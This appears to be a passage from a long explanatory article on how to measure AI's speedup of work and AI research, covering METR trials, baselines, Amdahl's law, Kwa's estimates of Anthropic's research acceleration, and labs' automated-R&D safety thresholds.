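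The value questions are better than those in earlier surveys, including Anthropic's polls of its own staff, but the answers are still beliefs. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a speedup of 0.84, meaning that developers worked more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people and one asked about value while the other measured speed, so the results don't contradict each other, though METR expects value to rise less than speed. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

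About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. There is no simple way to correct for these problems. Developers in the trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points, but subtracting 40 points from a 2026 survey answer would assume that those 16 people, who used much older tools, were typical.

### What the control group may use

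The group without AI always uses other tools, and the measured effect of AI depends partly on which ones. METR's first trial banned all generative AI, including AI code completion, but allowed search engines. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with projects that were probably already using some earlier AI tools. A small effect in that study would mean that Cursor adds little to older AI tools, but AI as a whole could still have a large effect.

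In studies of whether AI helps novices with biology that could be misused, the control group usually has the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work alone on a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use both AI models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results.

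Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. These results rule out a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 AI, but they are a poor guide to the effect of late-2026 models.

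Forecasters had expected much more, predicting on average 27% success with AI and 12% without. By the last week, participants without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI thought it was less helpful than they had at the start.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. If the control group had had no internet and the AI group had kept it, AI's measured effect would have included everything people learned from videos. Suppose that, out of 100 novices, 2 would succeed with neither the internet nor AI, 6 with the internet alone and 7 with both. AI's uplift over the internet alone is 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17. The ratio over having neither is 7 ÷ 2, or 3.5, but most of that is due to the internet. Anyone who might misuse biology already has the internet, so 1.17 is the relevant figure for the added risk.

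Creating an internet-only group now takes some effort. Search engines give AI answers by default, so researchers have to block them, and even then 4 of the 76 people reported occasionally using AI. With those answers blocked, the internet is close to that of 2021, the year OpenAI's risk framework uses as its baseline.

### When nobody can assign the tools by lot

Companies rarely let researchers decide by coin toss who gets AI. The usual alternative is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period:

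effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose AI adopters go from 10 units a month to 18, and non-adopters from 10 to 15. The adopters' raw ratio is 1.8, but the non-adopters' growth suggests the adopters would have reached 15 without AI. The effect is (18 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 3 units a month, and the adjusted speedup is 18 ÷ 15, or 1.2.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters over the same period assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, adopters would have changed by the same amount as non-adopters did. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to do so without AI. A firm that buys AI in the same month as it begins an ambitious project breaks the assumption, even if its earlier record matches that of the non-adopters. An interrupted time series instead projects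 the adopters' own earlier trend forward.

The analyst must also choose whether the "same amount" of change means the same number of units or the same percentage. If adopters had started at 20 and reached 36, adding the non-adopters' 5 units would give a counterfactual of 25 and a speedup of 1.44. Applying the non-adopters' 50% growth would give a counterfactual of 30 and a speedup of 1.2. The two methods give the same result only when both groups start at the same level or the non-adopters don't change.

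Colleagues can affect each other as well. If non-adopters have to review the extra code that adopters write, they may finish 14 units instead of 15. The estimated speedup would then rise to 1.29 because AI had slowed the comparison group.

Adoption usually happens at different times in different places, so a "staggered" design can compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't yet. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this design on records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They argue that the two groups' trends would have been parallel without AI because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by varying amounts that have little to do with a firm's growth. This is plausible, although a firm in a hurry to grow might also speed up its legal approval.

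| Measure | Change after adopting AI assistants | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the rise in commits was. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished work, measured by completed tasks and projects, and their estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%. It would be reasonable to claim that agents accelerated these firms' programming by 23% if the claim is about pull requests, but wrong if it is about finished software. The gain per user was probably higher, because the figures average over everyone at a firm that adopted AI, including people who hardly used it.

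A similar method works inside one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a firm with a "2x" AI mandate, compares each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they first used Cursor or Claude Code. It then subtracts the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. The study compares changes rather than output levels because adopters and non-adopters already differed before they had the tools.

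Gains can also fade, so the length of the study matters. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) follows Microsoft engineers who were using coding agents in the week of 5 January 2026, and uses non-adopters to estimate how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the agents. The engineers merged more than the estimate, and the gain lasted. In open-source projects, an early gain from Cursor faded within a few months.

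When almost everyone uses AI, researchers can compare periods of heavier and lighter use by the same person. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), another Microsoft study, does this for the coding assistant Copilot, using 43 weeks of data on 16,223 engineers. Because people both use Copilot more and produce more in busy weeks, the analysis holds coding time constant. Heavier use was associated with more pull requests, though the gains were smaller at the highest levels of use. This design doesn't need non-users, but it measures the effect of using more AI instead of less. It also misses any effect AI has by changing how long people spend coding.

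### Fewer people left to compare with

As AI spreads, fewer people work without it, and using them as the comparison can bias the estimated speedup in either direction. People who still agree to work without AI are often those who gain least from it, so a trial that relies on them underestimates the speedup. But regular AI users who have to stop for a day may be slower than they were before they adopted it, which exaggerates the speedup. If a task took someone 10 hours in 2022, and now takes them 12 hours without AI and 5 hours with it, the speedup is 2 relative to their 2022 time and 2.4 relative to their current time without AI. The 2 is the better measure of what they gained by adopting AI, while the 2.4 measures what they would lose if it disappeared tomorrow.

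Trials also get more expensive as AI improves, as METR points out, because someone has to do half the tasks without AI. Suppose a trial needs 100 tasks in each group, and each task takes an hour with AI. With a speedup of 2, the trial takes 300 hours of work, or $45,000 at $150 an hour. With a speedup of 10, it takes 1,100 hours and costs $165,000.

In its account of the second trial, METR lists six ways forward.

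| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | Leaves out long projects |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers refuse, and chance differences are larger |
| Giving everyone a fixed task | Nobody can choose the tasks | The task may be untypical |
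| Data from ordinary use | Large and cheap | Users and non-users differ |
| Questionnaires | Can cover work that is hard to time | People misjudge their gains |
| Tests of AI working alone | Need no human control group | Don't measure people working with AI |

Fixed tasks with good pay seem the best of these options for measuring speed. Higher pay should persuade more developers to take part, which matters because METR considers refusals the main reason the second trial was unreliable. Fixing the tasks also stops participants from withholding tasks where AI would help most. Using an untypical task is a serious weakness, as the simple web server showed, but researchers can reduce this problem by using many different tasks. Data from ordinary use can then show whether the gains also appear in real work.

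METR has since published a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), in which participants had eight hours of active work to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This doesn't mean their programs ended up 1.8 times as fast as the others', since improvements to a program usually get harder to find.

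Giving the control group an older model avoids the refusals, because nobody has to work without AI. But the 1.8 speedup then measures only the gain from one model to another, not the gain from having AI at all. Calculating the full gain would require multiplying 1.8 by Opus 4.6's speedup over unaided people on the same task, and measuring that speedup again requires people to work without AI.

Researchers might need to time people without AI only once. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a fixed set of tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person without AI. For each new model, researchers would then time only people who use it. With 50 tasks that take an hour each, this would cost around $10,000 per model. The weak point is the estimates, given how inaccurate developers' estimates were in METR's first trial. If researchers timed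 people practised at working without AI on even some of the tasks, while such people can still be found, later trials would have a measured baseline.

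## From more output to faster progress: AI research

A programmer who finishes tasks twice as fast does not necessarily make the company's research go twice as fast. AI companies and outside evaluators have published figures for several stages between coding and research progress, from how much code engineers write to how fast new models improve. For Anthropic in 2026, these figures range from less than 2x to 8x.

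### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much finished code into the company's shared codebase as before. The opening of its article measures code per quarter against a 2021–2025 baseline, while a later passage measures code per day against 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then climbed once Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it.

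Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed the figure in a note the following month and cites values for the two preceding quarters.

| Baseline for April–June 2026 | Code per person (2021–24 = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–24 | 1 | 8 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The figure of 8 compares engineers who have AI agents with engineers who had none. The figure of 3.2 mainly compares newer agents with older ones, because Claude was already writing most of the code by late 2025. The figure of 1.4 is growth over one quarter, down from 2.3 the quarter before.

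The flat years make 2024 a good baseline, because extending the earlier trend gives the same answer as using the 2024 level. The 2021–2025 average is slightly higher because it includes the first year of the climb. If 2025 averaged 1.75, halfway between 1 and 2.5, the five-year average would be (4 × 1 + 1.75) ÷ 5 = 1.15, and the ratio would be 7 instead of 8.

Anthropic attributes the increase to "the typical engineer", but Kwa reads it as a mean, the total code divided by the number of contributors. A few people running many agents can raise a mean a lot. If nine engineers in ten wrote 3 times as much code and the tenth wrote 53 times as much, the mean would be 8 times as high.

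Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines regardless of their quality.

### Why the whole job speeds up less

Even if every line were as useful as before, engineers and researchers also do work other than coding. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the gain for the whole. The formula now called Amdahl's law is:

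S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is the speedup of that part, and S is the speedup of the whole. If coding takes half the original time and becomes eight times as fast, S = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. If coding took no time, S would be only 2.

| Coding's share of the work | Speedup of the whole if coding is 8 times as fast | Limit if coding takes no time |
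|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

The law assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before, but it can take longer. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer's 40-hour week consists of 20 hours of coding, 4 of review and 16 of other work. With coding eight times as fast, the week's work takes 22.5 hours, which gives the 1.8-fold speedup in the table. If AI's code also takes twice as long to review, the work takes 26.5 hours and the speedup falls to 1.5-fold.

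AI may also speed up the other half of the job, including decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour during real work. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged that Claude Mythos Preview had suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time. Opus 4.5, from five months earlier, scored 51%. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was weak. On 127 moments when it was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so the 64% doesn't show that they could hand over these decisions.

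A second experiment covered a whole AI safety project, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it, or roughly 80 hours of work in total, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97%, but used 800 hours of agent time, about ten times as much, and about $18,000 of computing. Humans had also chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the 97% score overstates the advance for the company.

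### From eightfold code to 2.8-fold research

Kwa's estimate of the effect on researchers is higher than Amdahl's law gives. He used the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If C rises by a factor of M and N stays the same, Y rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

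Amdahl's law gives 1.8 for the same two inputs because it uses the 8 as an hourly speed. Kwa's 8 is the total amount of code people produced, which also depends on how they divide their time.

Suppose a researcher works eight hours a day, half of them on code, and produces one unit of work an hour. AI then makes her coding eight times as fast. If each piece of research needs equal amounts of code and other work, she codes for 53 minutes and spends the rest of the day on other work. She completes 7.1 units of each instead of 4, which is the 1.8-fold increase given by Amdahl's law. Her code output has also risen only 1.8-fold. If extra code is useful in itself, for instance to test each idea in more ways, she might keep coding for four hours. She produces 32 units of code and 4 of other work, so her combined output is √(32 × 4) = 11.3 instead of √(4 × 4) = 4, which is Kwa's 2.83-fold increase.

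With fixed proportions, code output could at most double, however fast coding became, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Kwa infers that the company's researchers must find the extra code worth having, because otherwise they would have spent the time on something else.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code can replace other work. Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0, and Cobb–Douglas to σ = 1. Kwa calculated what other values would imply, given that code output rose eightfold.

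| σ | Hourly coding speedup this requires | Time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. When code is a poor substitute for other work, only a huge hourly speedup in coding could have produced so much code, and that speedup frees time for other work. Kwa notes that the two effects cancel this neatly only because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4.

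The coding share matters far more. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says he is quite uncertain about it. A share of 30% would give 8^0.3, or 1.9, and a share of 70% would give 4.3. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

### Longer code and code of little use

The 2.83 treats each new line as equal to an old one. Kwa considers several ways in which this could be wrong.

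AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code that a large training run depends on. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also write more lines of code for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval). If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in output is 4.4-fold, and the researcher speedup is 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Even if the whole rise to 2.5 were padding, the later 3.2-fold rise would imply a speedup of √3.2, or 1.8.

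Low-value code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redesign of a project's statistics for one check. Nobody would have done this work by hand. He suggests that such code may be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, and that AI can speed up writing it more than twentyfold. A lot of it would raise the line count while adding little to research, just as Anthropic's 800 bug fixes added up to four years of hypothetical labour.

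People might also write code because it has become more fun. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way helps research most, so it would count enjoyable but useless code as valuable.

Kwa's central estimate after these corrections is about 2.5. It could be too low because he assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

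His colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold speedup plausible but thinks Kwa concluded too much from a single measure. Rush writes that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives a speedup of 1.6 times. The dispute is mostly about facts that Anthropic could check. Its engineers could review random samples of code from 2024 and 2026, without seeing the dates, and judge how much of each they would have missed if it had never been written.

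A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to Kwa's note, described another way output can grow faster than results. Their team could test more product ideas, but found good ones "about as often as before". If that means the same number of good ideas a month, the extra testing produced no more of them. If it means the same share of the ideas tested, testing twice as many would yield twice as many good ones.

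### Researchers also need computers

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which run on a limited supply of chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to:

(researcher speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a researcher speedup of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. This figure describes the pace of the company's research, so its closeness to the 1.8 that Amdahl's law gives for one person's work is a coincidence.

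| Source of the researcher speedup | Researchers | Research overall |
|---|---|---|
| Rush's figures in Kwa's formula | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Kwa's uncorrected model | 2.83 | 1.8 |
| Needed for a doubling | 3.5 | 2 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.1 |

In a March 2026 staff poll, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most code of little use. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes the tasks it helps with go eight times as fast, those tasks would have to make up 86% of the job to produce a fourfold gain.

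Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because developers in METR's trial misjudged their own gains. An earlier staff survey had similar weaknesses. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

In April 2026, a month after the poll, Anthropic said that progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that the gains were mostly in engineering. This doesn't contradict the poll, which was about people's output rather than the company's progress. But taken at face value, the fourfold gain in the poll implies that research is slightly more than twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains or computing power limits research more than the rule of thumb assumes. If the exponent for researchers were 0.4 instead of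 0.55, a fourfold gain would make research only 1.7 times as fast.

### Measuring the models' progress directly

A company can avoid most of these steps by plotting how capable its models are over time and checking whether the line gets steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that people can compare models of very different strength.

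According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, and the pace without AI would have been 1.18. The speedup from AI would then be 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, a little below the 1.7 that follows from Kwa's central estimate for the spring.

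The 80% is the least certain of these numbers, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material from the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, a critic explained the steeper line differently. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had learned to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's line steepened by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may reflect the same change in training a year later. If AI agents were the main cause, OpenAI's line should have steepened a second time, and the critic sees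 no sign that it did.

This is a serious objection because it uses another company as a comparison group. METR accepts part of the objection, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then. OpenAI's line stayed steep after 2024 without much help from agents, so the fact that Anthropic has kept up its pace is not enough to show that AI sustains it.

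It also matters whether the trend line jumped or became steeper, because help from AI should mainly make it steeper. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. The jump could come from size, since Mythos was a larger kind of model than the Opus series before it. METR's data rule out a jump with no change in slope, but with so few models, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

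### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind also looked for a change in trend and reached the opposite conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research and that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend line, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

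Meanwhile, AI's share of the coding had grown quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the proportion of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The growth in AI-written code may have been too recent to affect a model released in October, or it may not have sped up the step that limits progress.

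AI may have sped up progress even if the trend line stays straight. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, and AI could have made up the difference. Suppose the index rose 10 points last year and 10 points this year, but would have risen only 8 this year without AI. Progress this year was 1.25 times as fast as it would have been without AI, but the trend line doesn't show this because its slope didn't change.

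Another problem with Google's explanation of Argon is that computing power has grown throughout the industry for years, so the trend line already reflects much of that growth. To separate AI's contribution, Google would have to show how much computing power grew before and after the change, and how much that growth alone would have raised the index. METR and Google each had a result above an earlier trend, but they attributed their results to different causes, mainly on evidence that only insiders have seen.

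On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He also credited it with a faster release schedule, but did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

His statement and the October finding are partly about different things. AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before, just as computers are a major factor in weather forecasting every year. A release schedule is also a poor measure of progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they weren't four successive improvements, because they made different trade-offs between speed and depth.

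A faster schedule is a claim about speed, so it is still in some tension with the October report, which found no significant speedup. The report could not include the three models that came after Argon, and progress may have picked up since. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure or baseline in the published accounts of his interview. Adding the three later models to the October index would show whether the trend had changed, but not whether AI caused the change.

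### How computing power confounds the trend

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers often multiply the two to get "effective compute".

In Anthropic's policy example, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in a year instead of 9-fold. If computing power and efficiency each normally contribute a factor of 3, a company could reach 81-fold growth by using 27 times as much computing power, with efficiency improving no faster than usual. If computing power still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress in one.

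According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the computing power used for Claude models. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

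If that is right, large training runs are not the main confounder. But researchers also use computing power to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kwa estimates that this computing power grows threefold a year. By the rule of thumb above, that alone would multiply the speed of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, in a year, though some of the gain only maintains the old pace as new ideas get harder to find. A company that bought chips for experiments faster than before could speed up its algorithmic progress with no extra help from AI, and this would not be visible from its training runs.

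### Safety thresholds with a baseline inside

Whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold depends on the baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold, in force since July 2026, as a doubling of the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause.

METR's baseline differs slightly. It is an average over 19 months, and Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for the last eight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose at 10 points a year in the first 11 months and 14 in the last eight, and is rising at 24 now.

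| Baseline | Points per year | Current pace ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole period | 12 | 2 |
| Fastest stretch | 14 | 1.7 |
| Only the stretch before coding agents | 10 | 2.4 |

The right ratio, 1.7 or 2.4, depends on whether AI was already contributing much in 2025, which the policy's writers have to decide.

Small differences in an estimate matter when the threshold is a speedup of exactly 2. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. No measurement of this kind is accurate to 1.5%, so 1.97 is not evidence that the speedup was below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from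 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

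According to the LessWrong critic, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024. A threshold based only on pace would have been met then, before AI could have been responsible. The condition about automation excludes such cases, but it requires a company to estimate what share of the change AI caused, and that is the number with the weakest public evidence.

Keeping the baseline in the past is sensible. If the policy compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace and stayed there would measure a speedup of 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, even though AI was still developing twice as fast as it used to.

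OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is much higher, at five times the pace of 2024. Even the top of METR's range for Anthropic, 2.9, would fall well short of it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead sets "critical capability levels" for several risks, including machine-learning research, so the company also has to judge what its models can do.

### What forecasters do with the number

Dividing a forecast by the speedup assumes that the speedup stays constant. Suppose some capability is six years away at the old pace. If the speedup instead doubles every year from a starting value m, the time T in years satisfies:

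m × (2^T − 1) ÷ ln 2 = 6

| Speedup today | What it measures | Years if constant | Years if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest result | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | METR, all developers | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | METR's highest result | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Staff poll | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | Lines of code | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are mistakes because neither figure measures the pace of progress. Someone who uses the code figure and assumes a constant speedup would expect the capability in nine months instead of a little over three years.

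The choice of speedup matters less if the speedup keeps growing. METR's lowest and highest results differ by more than three years in the column where the speedup stays constant, and by one year in the column where it grows. A forecaster who assumes annual doubling gets a short timeline even from a speedup of 1.1, so that assumption needs at least as much support as the measurement.

The most dramatic forecasts after METR's assessment depend on that kind of growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This gives the forecasts some support but is little evidence of how fast the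 speedup would grow.

Cotra also works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers are working. If computing power grows no faster than before, training methods must be improving two to three times as fast. She assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally, so the researchers' speedup must be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, she raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

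Kwa estimated that researchers would need to be only 3.5 times as fast for the pace of progress to double, because he applied the rule of thumb to research as a whole and did not separate out the progress that comes from larger training runs. The same observed doubling implies that researchers are 3.5 times as fast under Kwa's model and 10 times as fast under Cotra's. Staff reports of a 12-fold speedup fit Cotra's model better, but self-reports of this kind have been too high before.

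Forecasters can also count the same acceleration twice. Anthropic writes that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every four months instead of every seven. Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, a task that takes a person a month, or about 170 working hours, is 3.4 doublings away, which is 24 months at the old rate and 14 at the new one. Dividing the 14 months by METR's speedup factor of 1.9 gives 7 months, but the four-month rate already includes whatever speedup AI has provided.

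Even that change of rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic's examples are Claude Opus 3 at four minutes in March 2024, a model at an hour and a half a year later, and another at 12 hours a year after that. The increase was 22-fold in the first year, a doubling every 2.7 months, and 8-fold in the second, a doubling every four months. These three models show no acceleration, though they are too few to show that progress slowed. The acceleration appears only when they are compared with the seven-month rate, which comes from a longer record that includes other companies' models.

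## What a sound uplift claim reports

Anyone who claims that AI sped up an activity could usually have chosen from several baselines. Readers can judge the choice only if they know how the speaker made it and what the alternatives would have given. A sound claim reports nine things, in this order:

1. The activity and the unit, including whose work counts.
2. The baseline, fixed before anyone sees the result.
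3. The reason for choosing that reference period.
4. The full series, with every period for which a count exists.
5. The tools that the comparison group could use.
6. The quality of the work, judged the same way with and without AI.
7. Whatever else changed, such as staff, money, rules or computing power.
8. The speedup against several reasonable baselines.
9. The result that would have counted as no effect, also fixed in advance.

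A figure can change a lot depending on whose work it counts. The figure of 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran covers only American strikes. CSIS adds more than 750 targets struck by Israel in the same 24 hours, although Israel announced 500.

A sound uplift claim includes a reason for its choice of reference period, because critics will dispute that choice. For example, Airwars does not consider the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan directly comparable with the Iran campaign, because those wars relied mainly on ground troops. That objection is weaker for the first nights of the bombing of Iraq in 2003 than for the years that followed.

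In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who have run trials, and recommend naming the technology that AI displaced when describing the comparison group's tools. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so Copilot's measured effect is partly a comparison with autocomplete. Baselines also go out of date as AI spreads into ordinary software, but constantly updating them can hide gradual growth, which another interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. Reporting one fixed and one current baseline avoids both problems.

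"No effect" has to be defined as a range, since no measurement comes out at a speedup of exactly 1. A team might decide beforehand that any speedup between 0.95 and 1.05 is too small to matter. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a trial in which the estimated uplift was between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That interval includes both no change and a doubling. To show no effect, the whole interval would have to fit within the range set beforehand.

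### Choosing among baselines afterwards

Suppose AI has no effect on some activity, and every available baseline is an imperfect guess at the counterfactual. About two thirds of the time, the resulting speedup falls between 0.67 and 1.5. Someone who commits to one baseline in advance has a 16% chance of reporting a speedup above 1.5. Someone who tries five and reports the highest has a 58% chance, and will typically report about 1.6. With ten baselines, the typical figure is 1.9. (These numbers assume that the errors are independent. Baselines with similar errors inflate the result less.)

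This can happen without dishonesty, because each baseline may be defensible on its own. The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers file their plan in a public registry before they collect data. It protects less well against a selective historical baseline, because the historical figures are already available. Someone who knows that 2018 was a slow year can still preregister it as the baseline. When the figures are already known, the best remedy is to publish the result for every reasonable baseline.

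In an invented example, a city planning office adopts AI at the start of 2025 and decides 198 permit applications a month in 2026.

| Baseline | Decisions per month | Speedup | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest month before AI | 220 | 0.9 | Is an average month now better than the old record? |
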